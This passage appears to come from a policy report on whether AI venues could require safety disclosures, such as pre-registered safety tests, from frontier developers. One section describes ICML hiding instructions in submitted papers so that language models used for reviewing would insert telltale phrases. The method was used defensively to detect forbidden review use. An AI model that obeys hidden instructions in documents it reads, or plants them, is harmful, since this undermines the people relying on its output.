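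The approach was still lenient in 2026. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the main review alone decides which papers to accept, and that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When the program committee has rejected papers for gross violations of the code of ethics, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. A team that broke the code would therefore mainly lose time, unless the organisers used the harsher sanctions in the conference handbook.

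### The checklist question on safeguards

The checklist that replaced impact statements in 2021 covers much more than ethics. NeurIPS (2021) developed it with dozens of researchers and borrowed some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. The version in the NeurIPS (2026) author template has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences.

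Question 11, the closest to a safety condition, asks whether the paper describes safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. The guidance suggests safeguards such as usage guidelines, limits on access and safety filters. It says effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks authors to make a "best faith effort".

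NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper that lacks the checklist, but says that answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. The conference can therefore easily enforce the rule that authors must answer, while reviewers decide how much the answers matter. This leniency is reasonable because authors are more likely to admit a weakness if doing so won't get their paper rejected. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

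Like the code of ethics, the question is about release, not the research itself. The imaginary team had not decided whether to release its model, so it could reasonably answer "N/A".

Another question, about computing resources, comes closer to the purpose of pre-registration. Its guidance tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed or preliminary runs. An honest answer would reveal that unreported runs exist, but not their results. A conference could adapt this question for dangerous-capability tests by asking how many times the authors ran each test and how many of those runs they left out.

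Some AI venues treat checklists more strictly. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for several language-processing conferences, can desk-reject papers whose authors systematically leave questions unanswered. Its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced a policy of publishing completed checklists alongside accepted papers. NeurIPS publishes its checklists too. Publication gives authors a reason to be careful, since anyone who knows the project can spot a false answer.

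Checking thousands of justifications takes time, so NeurIPS has tested whether a language model could help. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an automated assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers, and authors volunteered 234 papers. The main complaint was inaccuracy, raised by 20 of 52 respondents. The team also found that authors could improve their marks by inventing justifications. Models have improved a lot since 2024 and would probably make fewer mistakes now, but an invented justification could still be hard to catch.

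### Whether checklists changed what authors report

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether conference checklists work, reported in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). They then excluded the theoretical papers, leaving 52,328.

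The model recorded whether each paper documented seven items: a step-by-step outline of the algorithm (pseudocode), a link to the code, a public dataset, the division of data for training and testing, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The team checked the model's answers against human labels for 160 papers. The model was very accurate on most items and somewhat less reliable on data division, software and settings.

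Reporting improved over the decade. The share of papers that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8 to 43 per cent, and the share that provided both code and public data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose results other people could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 per cent. This estimate is shaky, and much less certain than the reporting figures, because it relies on success rates from an earlier study with only 22 relevant papers.

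To see whether checklists had caused it, the team compared the speed of improvement before and after each conference introduced one. NeurIPS did so in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR introduced an optional reproducibility statement in 2022, which the team counted as a checklist. For each item at each conference, the team fitted one straight line to the years before the change and another to the years after. If checklists helped, the second line should usually be steeper.

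It was steeper in only 15 of the 35 comparisons. If checklists made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 15 would be steeper 84 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.84). At least 23 would have had to be steeper for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The table shows how the 15 were distributed, along with the trends at NeurIPS, which has had a checklist for longest.

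| Item | Conferences with a steeper trend afterwards (of 5) | NeurIPS trend, 2014–2018 (percentage points a year) | NeurIPS trend, 2019–2024 (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 2 | −0.94 | 0.59 |
| Code | 1 | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Public dataset | 2 | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Data division | 1 | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| Hardware | 5 | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| Software versions | 3 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Experimental settings | 1 | −0.80 | 3.06 |

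Hardware was the exception, with reporting speeding up at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the trend amounts to a rise of almost 60 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. The NeurIPS checklist asks directly about computing resources, and authors already know the answer and can add it in a sentence. Part of the increase might be an artefact, since NeurIPS publishes completed checklists with the papers and the language model could have counted answers given there. Even so, the result suggests that asking works best when answering takes little effort and carries no risk. Reporting which safety tests a team ran would take almost as little effort, but the answer might be embarrassing.

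The study is good evidence that checklists were not the main reason for the improvement. Authors had already begun sharing far more code and data before any of these conferences had a checklist, and the increase did not generally speed up afterwards. A venue that introduces a safety condition might likewise see reporting improve and wrongly credit the condition.

But the study can't show that checklists had no effect, partly because it compares slopes. If 40 per cent of papers reported an item every year before a checklist arrived, and 80 per cent every year afterwards, both slopes would be zero and the comparison would show no effect, even though reporting had doubled. A rising trend can also slow because there is less room to improve. By 2024, 91 per cent of papers used a public dataset, so that share could hardly keep rising at its old pace.

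The test also counts only the direction of each change, so the huge increase in hardware reporting at NeurIPS has the same weight as a tiny increase in code sharing at IJCAI. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, so each of its post-checklist trends rests on two data points. The 35 comparisons are not fully independent, because many researchers submit to several of these conferences and probably keep the same habits at each.

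The study also had no comparison group. Progress might have slowed without checklists, and researchers who dislike such requirements may have sent their papers elsewhere, which Coakley and colleagues say they could not control for. At NeurIPS alone, five of the seven trends became steeper. That could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the overall result as proof that checklists failed.

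The study's biggest limitation here is that these checklists were mild. NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer, and ICLR's statement is optional. The study therefore tests what happens when a conference asks authors for information, and provides little evidence about what would happen if it refused papers that lacked it. Medical journals made their rule a condition of acceptance, and even they got mixed results.

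There is no sign that company researchers reported less than academics, which is more encouraging for a rule aimed at companies. Papers with at least one company author documented an item more often than purely academic papers in 200 of 378 comparisons and less often in 177, a difference small enough to be chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may publish mainly the work they are content to share, in which case the figures are weak evidence about the research they keep to themselves.

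### Rules that software could enforce

Conferences have been much tougher when they could prove a breach. In the clearest case, ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers had used language models when this was forbidden. To catch them, Agarwal and colleagues hid an instruction in each paper telling language models to include two phrases in the review. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, and the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both was very unlikely to be innocent. In trials before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

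The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, and a person checked every one. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even a single review. Of the 506 reviewers responsible, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers they had submitted, and ICML rejected those papers. The other 108 had no submission tied to their reviewing, so the organisers could delete their reviews but had no paper to reject.

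Reviewers could hardly call the rule unfair, because ICML had exempted anyone who strongly preferred to use a language model from the ban and had warned in its *LLM Policy* that violators might lose their own submissions. The penalty probably also hurt co-authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers imposed it anyway, which suggests that a large conference will accept considerable anger if its evidence is strong enough.

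The evidence in the NeurIPS position-paper track was weaker. A commercial program called Pangram estimated which passages of each paper a language model had written. In the first run, it flagged every passage in 28.2 per cent of the submissions. The track chairs then switched to shorter passages of about 100 words, so that a few AI-written sentences would not cause a long passage to be flagged. They accepted that more violations would go undetected as a result.

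They matched the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Of the 178 papers they desk-rejected, 77 had at least 90 per cent of their passages flagged by the program. Another 79 had at least 80 per cent flagged, and their authors' other submissions had raised suspicion. The remaining 22 had at least 50 per cent flagged, and their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it. The 123 authors or teams allowed to appeal had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance of the paper without AI.

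The treatment of those 22 papers is a useful model for safety disclosure. A declaration is hard to verify, but a conference can decide that if one is false or missing, it will need less other evidence to reject the paper. An author who ran safety tests but declared "none" would then be taking a risk, because a colleague or a later company report might reveal them.

Enforcement by software still has weaknesses. The chairs tested Pangram on ten text samples, trying a range of permitted and forbidden uses of AI, and it flagged none of the clearly permitted uses. Ten samples is a small basis for rejecting 178 papers, although earlier audits had put Pangram's rate of false accusations below 0.1 per cent. The chairs also chose the passage length after seeing the first results, in order to protect authors. Under a pre-registration rule, a team that adjusted a safety test in this way would have to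 explain the change.

Other conferences have adopted rules that are easier for authors to satisfy. ICLR lets authors use language models if they disclose it, and desk-rejects papers with extensive undisclosed use. NeurIPS (2026) now requires anyone who submits a dataset to include information on its responsible use in a standard file format. Software can check whether the file is present and complete. It could check a list of safety tests in the same way, but not a company's conduct during training.

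### A compulsory ethics section

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, is stricter about how people do their research. Every submission must include an ethics section on the harm that could come from doing the work as well as from publishing it. Security researchers often probe systems that other people depend on, so the experiments themselves can do damage. The program committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

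Frontier AI research has the same feature, so this is a better precedent than the NeurIPS question on safeguards. The imaginary team could not answer "N/A" on the grounds that it had no plans to release its model. It would have to explain who might have been hurt if the model had misbehaved during training, what precautions it took and why the research was worth the remaining risk. Writing this explanation would be much less work than writing a safety case, and academics could do it as easily as companies.

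Reviewers would still depend on the authors' own account. A compulsory section makes it awkward to ignore a danger, and a conference can later punish authors who lie in it, but it can't reveal a danger that the authors failed to notice. Experience with the 2020 impact statements also suggests that some authors would write a few vague sentences unless reviewers were willing to send the section back.

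### How *Nature*'s reviewers obtained safety tests

Journals can also get safety evidence from a frontier developer just by having reviewers ask for it. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on how it had trained R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Eight experts reviewed the paper and objected that it included too little about safety. DeepSeek then added an account of how it had tested R1 and how the model compared with its rivals.

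DeepSeek added results from public safety benchmarks, tests in many languages, and attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests. It concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with an external system that screens risky conversations. It also acknowledged that people who download the model could weaken its protections by retraining it.

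These reviewers obtained test results and a comparison with other models, which is more than the NeurIPS checklist would have required. A company could satisfy question 11 of the checklist with a sentence or two about safeguards. The reviewers could get more because a journal can send a paper back for months of revision. At NeurIPS, authors can include new results in their replies to reviewers, but they cannot submit a revised paper during the response period.

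The review gave readers better information about R1, but anyone had been able to download the model since January. DeepSeek did not have to commit to a danger threshold or register its tests in advance, so readers had no independent record of which tests it had planned or how many it had run. The company's claim of moderate safety also depended on which rivals and benchmarks it chose for comparison.

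*Nature*'s reviewers had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish there. If DeepSeek had found their requests too burdensome, it could have withdrawn the paper and kept distributing the model. Its cooperation doesn't show how many other companies would accept the same demands, especially if the tests might find their models less than moderately safe.

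## Whether frontier developers need to publish

Other frontier developers would answer reviewers' questions about safety, as DeepSeek did, only if a good venue offered them something they couldn't get by putting the same document on their own website. A developer will accept a safety condition if that benefit outweighs the burden of complying. A developer with only a mild wish to publish might therefore agree to list the safety tests it ran, but it would need a much stronger motive to spend months writing a safety case.

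Vishwarupe and colleagues believe developers send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS for the legitimacy of peer review. A developer might want that legitimacy to attract researchers, to get credit for discoveries, to reassure regulators and customers, or to influence what other people work on. Of these motives, attracting researchers has the best evidence.

### Recruiting and keeping researchers

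Many scientists will take lower pay for a job that lets them publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the offers made to individual postdoctoral biologists who had several to choose from, and found that the jobs that let them publish paid less. Comparing salaries across different people would have hidden this effect, because the best scientists get better offers of every kind. Suppose a strong candidate can earn $100,000 with freedom to publish or $110,000 without it, and a weaker candidate can earn $70,000 or $80,000. If the strong candidate takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the job without, publishing appears to raise pay by $20,000, although it costs either of them $10,000.

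Scientists differ in how much they value publishing. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company research jobs that differed in how freely they could publish. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden. But more able scientists tended to care more, so a firm that banned publication would have to pay extra or settle for weaker staff. Sauermann and Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, while more than a third would have given it up for no extra pay.

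These studies are old, and none was specifically about AI. Developments in AI since then suggest that companies can restrict publication and still hire. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that big technology companies had spent a decade luring academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

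Over the same period, universities grew more worried about losing staff to those companies. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The comparison mixes age with talent, since veterans have more reasons to stay. But if freedom to publish were essential for hiring, the companies should have struggled to attract these researchers. Higher pay and access to the best models may have made up for the lost freedom, although nobody can count the researchers who were put off.

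Companies use publications to find recruits, but a developer can do this without publishing anything itself, by reading conference proceedings and hiring the authors.

A developer can also pay its researchers not to publish. If it employs 300 researchers and each wants an extra $50,000 a year to give up conference papers, the total would be $15 million a year, a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. But filling in some registry entries costs far less than that, so a developer that saved $15 million by letting its staff publish would probably accept the paperwork. It would be much less willing to accept a condition that might force it to reveal an alarming test result just before a product launch.

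### Credit and influence

Company papers already get more attention than most. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using their acknowledgements to identify who funded them. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that declared no funding.

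Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that big technology companies depend less than they used to on top conferences for citations and visibility. The citation counts they give are poor evidence for this, because all the papers counted had appeared at those conferences, so we can't tell how the same work would have done elsewhere. Their examples are more persuasive. Meta released the technical report on its LLaMA model only as a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. Both became standard references for the field. These reports were among their companies' most important work, which is evidence against the belief that developers save such work for NeurIPS.

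Developers often influence research through what they build rather than through their papers. Researchers frequently cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's free software for building models, because so many of them use the software. If a conference had refused the paper, people could still have downloaded PyTorch. Eastwood writes for MIT Sloan that companies now lead basic AI research and influence its direction because they have computing power and data that universities lack. Academics who want to study the most capable models have to study the companies' models, whether or not the companies have published papers about them.

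Firms can still gain from taking part in open science. Sauermann and Roach cite research finding that firms became more productive in their own research when they published, and some firms reward their scientists for publishing. A company whose staff write papers and discuss them with outsiders will probably hear about useful ideas sooner. But staff can also attend a conference and talk to people without presenting their company's best work.

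### Regulators, investors and customers

AI developers have less need than drug companies to publish in journals to win customers. A software firm can learn more about a model's usefulness by trying it on its own code for an afternoon than by reading a paper. It can't test that quickly whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, so it could learn more from peer review about safety than about performance. But few customers seem likely to choose a supplier based on this kind of safety, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

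The law also gives developers little reason to publish in journals or at conferences. If NeurIPS rejected a company's safety paper, the company's filings under the New York and California laws would be just as valid.

There is good evidence that an AI company can become very valuable without publishing research. In July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues posted a study on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, that covered 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a research paper. But the study doesn't show that frontier developers have stopped publishing. Its sample leaves out Google and other large firms, and includes companies that work on narrower products such as driverless cars. OpenAI had the most citations in the sample, and Anthropic was also near the top.

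Health start-ups were similar before the AI boom. Healthcare Dive reported on a study in which the most valuable start-up, Intarcia Therapeutics, was worth $5.5 billion and had published six papers on its main product, none with more than 50 citations. The researchers argued that showing data confidentially to investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". That is a sensible standard for companies, but the start-ups had raised their money anyway, which suggests that investors were satisfied with less.

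Companies care about looking reasonably open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results and said that the industry was withholding key information. Part of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies added to the index that year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

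The five Frontier Model Forum members that the index scored, all leading developers, came in the middle. The index's researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, they might comply with a safety condition that most of their rivals had accepted, to avoid standing out, but they would have little reason to go first.

### The retreat from conferences

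Companies now account for a smaller share of conference papers than they did around 2020. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers at five leading conferences with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined noticeably by 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar pattern in funding, with the share of papers that acknowledged industry funding rising from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipping to 9 per cent in 2022.

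Companies' share of papers can fall even while they publish more of them. The five conferences in the study by Coakley and colleagues published 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024, so the companies' share would have had to fall by more than half for their number of papers to fall. Much of the decline in their share may reflect the rapid growth in papers from universities.

The funding figures have further weaknesses. They stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and leave out NeurIPS because the database did not cover it. They also miss papers whose authors forgot to acknowledge their funding or saw no need to acknowledge the company they worked for. Gnewuch and Ruas mention explanations unrelated to secrecy, such as cost-cutting and the growing popularity of preprints during the pandemic.

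Which research companies submit probably matters more than how much they submit. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic habits, and that companies have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. A conference could then receive thousands of company papers but very little of the research that goes into frontier models. The imaginary team's new training method is the kind of result a company would want to keep from its rivals.

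Google is the clearest example of this change. Its researchers presented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, at NeurIPS in 2017, and competitors used it to build rival products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now.

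Google DeepMind kept publishing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its long account of how it hopes to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, came out the same month. A company can publish its safety plans while keeping its training methods secret, and it is unclear how many papers the rules have delayed or stopped. But an embargo weakens a conference's position even if the paper is later submitted. After a six-month wait and several months of peer review, the model in the paper may be out of date and its successor already on sale.

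### Recognition without a venue

A developer that skips peer review can still get its work noticed and, in some cases, checked. Developers usually publish a system card, which can come out on the day they release a model. Customers, journalists and officials can read it months before a conference could have decided on a paper.

In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 mathematics papers written by AI. According to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026), Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. Although he was criticising the release, his response shows that leading mathematicians could not ignore the papers just because no journal had accepted them.

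Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted it. The committee also said that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit, according to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

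OpenAI had therefore won expert approval for a historic result in about a month. Journals still have some relevance even here, because the Clay Mathematics Institute will not award a Millennium Prize until a full solution has appeared in a recognised publication and stood for two years. But the $1 million prize is too small to change how a company of OpenAI's size behaves.

A proof is unusually easy to accept without a journal, because anyone with the right software can check the logic. But outsiders usually can't see or repeat the tests behind a safety claim, such as a statement that a model is below a danger threshold, so the approval of independent reviewers should be worth more. This is the best reason to think that journals and conferences might have some influence over safety papers even after losing it over capabilities papers.

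Companies may still prefer to get that approval from governments. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that, after a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

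The companies had good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them could have helped criminals. But they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and safety conditions ought to cover models that can break widely used cryptography. Conferences had no say in how the companies tested or contained those models, because there was no paper to refuse. The companies still got public credit for the discovery and official confirmation that it was real.

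### Which authors a venue could influence

Closed developers, which sell access to their models without letting anyone download them, have the least to lose if a conference refuses their papers. A conference can probably get them to disclose which safety tests they ran for a paper they already want to publish, but it is unlikely to change how they train a model they would rather not discuss.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, have stronger reasons to want a respected venue. They need strangers to trust the model enough to build on it, and a paper reveals less when competitors can already examine the model. DeepSeek's willingness to add safety tests for *Nature* fits this explanation, although one company is weak evidence. But people had already downloaded R1 when the paper appeared, so a condition would have to require registration before testing, and the developer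 would have to care about a future paper early enough to comply.

Researchers at companies often want to publish more than their employers do. A conference paper helps them if they change jobs, and some joined to contribute to public knowledge. Sauermann and Roach warn that scientists who accept lower pay mainly to build a reputation may later demand more money or leave. This gives valuable employees some bargaining power, but they are more likely to use it to get permission to publish than to change the company's safety tests. If the imaginary team had already persuaded its managers to release the training method, it could probably persuade them to let it register a hacking test as well. This would be much harder if the conference also required details of the company's security. Authors are therefore more likely to meet a condition they can satisfy themselves than one that needs approval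 from senior executives.

University researchers depend on venues the most, because they need publications to get jobs, promotions and grants. They rarely train frontier models themselves, but they write papers with people who do. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research finding that collaborations between large technology companies and universities produced the most influential papers. A company that wants such a partner generally has to let the partner publish, and the academics could insist on meeting the venue's condition from the start of the project. If the condition were too demanding, the company could hire the academics instead.

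## Whether preprints defeat the condition

Anyone who posts a paper on arXiv can find readers without a conference's approval. Other researchers may cite the paper and build on it for months before a reviewer opens it, so a safety condition can't stop it from circulating. The condition can still influence what researchers do earlier, because a team that didn't register a test in advance can't fix that once it decides it wants the paper accepted.

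### How far ahead of review papers run

DeepSeek's R1 shows how long the gap between preprint and journal publication can be. DeepSeek-AI (2025) described the training method in *DeepSeek-R1*, a preprint dated 22 January 2025, the month the company released the model. *Nature* published the reviewed paper 238 days later, on 17 September. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in the article that almost all of that year's work on training language models by reinforcement (rewarding them for good answers) "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". DeepSeek did not update the arXiv preprint until January 2026, so for more than three months after the *Nature* paper came out, arXiv still showed the version written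 before reviewers asked for more on safety.

Few papers attract that much attention, but many appear before review. Sutton and Gong (2017) found that 48 per cent of the papers ICML accepted that year had been on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that 1,934 (36 per cent) of all 5,361 submissions to ICML 2021, including rejected ones, were on arXiv before review ended. More than half of these had gone online over a month before the submission deadline.

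The share was lower at ICLR, where Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 1,486 early preprints among 10,297 papers from 2018 to 2022. But ICLR makes submissions public, so a paper missing from arXiv wasn't necessarily hidden. Elazar and colleagues also estimated that posting early made little difference to a paper's chance of acceptance, so authors have little reason to wait.

These counts are several years old, and early posting has probably become more common. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and related fields, and nine described preprinting as a norm in their community. One language-processing researcher used to wait until acceptance to post papers, but said the ACL conference had since dropped its ban on earlier posting.

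It is harder to say how many citations a paper collects before acceptance. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) found that computer science papers posted before acceptance had 65 per cent more citations in the year after the conference than papers posted later. That figure excludes citations from before the conference, and the difference may arise because better papers are posted earlier.

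Papers that a conference rejects usually stay in circulation too. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched 77.1 per cent of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to records in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, although ICLR accepted only 26 to 33 per cent each year. Even if every accepted paper was matched, about two-thirds of the rest must have been too. Some of those will have appeared at another conference rather than as preprints.

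Studies that test language models are often out of date before they are submitted. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 such studies, many of them about medical uses. Among those published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97 per cent came out after the successor did. Of the journal articles that appeared after a successor and had usable records, 80.6 per cent reached the journal when the successor was already out. Faster peer review would therefore do little to make these studies more timely. Developers can test their own models much sooner than these researchers could, but a conference that first asks about safety at submission will often be asking about a model that people already use.

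### What posting early can't undo

Suppose the imaginary team with the new training method finishes its model in February, runs its 50 hacking exercises in March, posts a preprint in April and submits the paper in May. If the conference asks for safety evidence only at submission, reviewers will read it over the summer. By then rivals will have had the method since April and the company may already be selling the model, so rejecting the paper in September would not reverse either.

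If the conference requires a registration dated before the test, the team has to register in March or lose the option of submitting. A drug company faces the same choice when it starts a trial. The team's April preprint doesn't restore that option, because the registration will still be missing or late.

The team's decision to register depends on how much acceptance would add to what the preprint already gives it. Let *V* be that extra benefit, *c* the burden of registering, and *p* the chance that the team will submit the paper and get it accepted. Registering is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than *c*. If registering takes two days and acceptance is worth 60 days of work to the team, *p* must be above 1 in 30. A team with a 20 per cent chance of submitting, and a 25 per cent chance of acceptance if it does, has a *p* of 1 in 20, so registering is worthwhile. It would not be if the preprint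 brought so much recognition that acceptance added only 30 days' worth of benefit. Fear of having to report an alarming score would raise *c*, perhaps by a lot.

Preprints seem to be taking over some of the value of acceptance. Richardson, a researcher quoted in Grove's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, thinks that in AI a complete paper on arXiv can bring status by itself. But some of the academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed complained that preprints get too little recognition, and most authors have gone on to seek peer review. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) estimated that about 77 per cent of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 ended up in a peer-reviewed venue. That share fell over the decade, and it covers all of computer science, so it is weak evidence about the companies that train frontier models.

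A developer that has already decided against peer review has a *p* of zero, and the rule gives it no reason to register. Most of the important companies have been in this group. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American.

Requiring registration before testing also leaves a gap unrelated to preprints, because a developer can release a model before testing it. DeepSeek could have fully complied with such a rule by registering every safety test it added for *Nature*'s reviewers and running each one as planned, months after people had begun to download R1. A venue that wanted to influence release would have to require developers to finish the registered tests before releasing the model. It should apply this requirement only to developers' papers about their own models, since outside researchers often can't test a model until it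 is released.

### Comparing the registration with the preprint

A conference could refuse any paper whose authors registered a test after they had already posted its results. arXiv keeps a dated history of each paper's versions, so software could compare those dates with the registration date in seconds. If a score appears in an April preprint, the test that produced it can't have started in May. The preprint helps the conference, which might otherwise have no evidence from outside the company that the results existed by April.

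The check would catch only careless authors, because a team that rehearsed its test in secret could still register it before posting the paper. The conference would also need to find the first version of the paper that reported the test, because a team could post its programming scores in April and then register and run a hacking test in June without doing anything wrong.

Conferences would have to ask authors to list their preprints, since some change the title before publication. Sutton and Gong report that in 2017 ACL asked authors whether they had posted a preprint on arXiv and rejected without review any paper with an undisclosed one. The organisers should do the comparison themselves, because reviewers at these conferences are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. That anonymity is already weak. In a survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 36 per cent of the ICML 2021 reviewers who responded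 admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing.

A conference could go further and forbid preprints until it has made a decision. Some venues have done this to protect anonymity. IEEE INFOCOM, a networking conference, barred authors from posting before acceptance, and ACL's former ban ran from a month before the deadline until the end of review. Such a ban would let the conference control when a paper appears, but only for authors who care more about acceptance than about being first. A company with a product to launch probably wouldn't wait. The ban would also delay useful safety research, and ACL's decision to drop its own suggests that it would be hard to keep in such a fast-moving field.

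### What preprint servers can require

Preprint servers could set conditions too. medRxiv, which hosts medical preprints, asks authors to confirm that they have registered any clinical trial they report and to give its registration number. Authors who registered late can still post the paper, but medRxiv asks them to explain why. This is milder than ICMJE's rule for journals, and it is unclear how often authors answer accurately. Most late registrants who answered a similar question from *The BMJ* got it wrong, so an AI preprint server would probably learn more by asking for the dates of registration and the first test than by asking a yes-or-no question.

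medRxiv also attaches a notice to preprints, warning that the research has not been through peer review and "should not be used to guide clinical practice". An AI server could likewise warn that nobody independent had checked a paper's safety claims. This would be cheap, but readers tend to stop noticing a warning that appears on every paper, and the notice wouldn't follow the claim into a news story or a sales presentation. A more informative label would state whether the authors had registered their safety tests, and when. Readers could then tell a registered test from an unregistered one without having to trust the server's opinion of either.

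arXiv has already imposed stricter rules, though for quality rather than safety. In October 2025 it stopped considering review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). arXiv had never officially taken these kinds of paper, but its moderators had often let them in. The Decoder explains that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and now relies more on outside peer review.

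arXiv could in principle treat papers with frontier safety claims the same way. The venues' safety condition would then apply on arXiv too, and moderators would not have to judge any evidence. But a paper like DeepSeek's would have reached arXiv eight months later, and so would a paper on a safeguard that other developers could have used. Ordinary research papers are the reason arXiv exists, and the 2025 rule left them alone.

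Other recent arXiv rules deal with the flood of papers written with AI. Gault (2026) reports that new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author since January 2026. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it, and 404 Media reports that they face a further requirement on later submissions. CERN Courier (2026) gives the standard of proof as "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A moderator can find such evidence in the paper itself, but a paper whose author left out five bad runs of a hacking test would contain none.

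On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, and it might have risen faster without the cap. One month is too short to judge the cap's effect. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it began.

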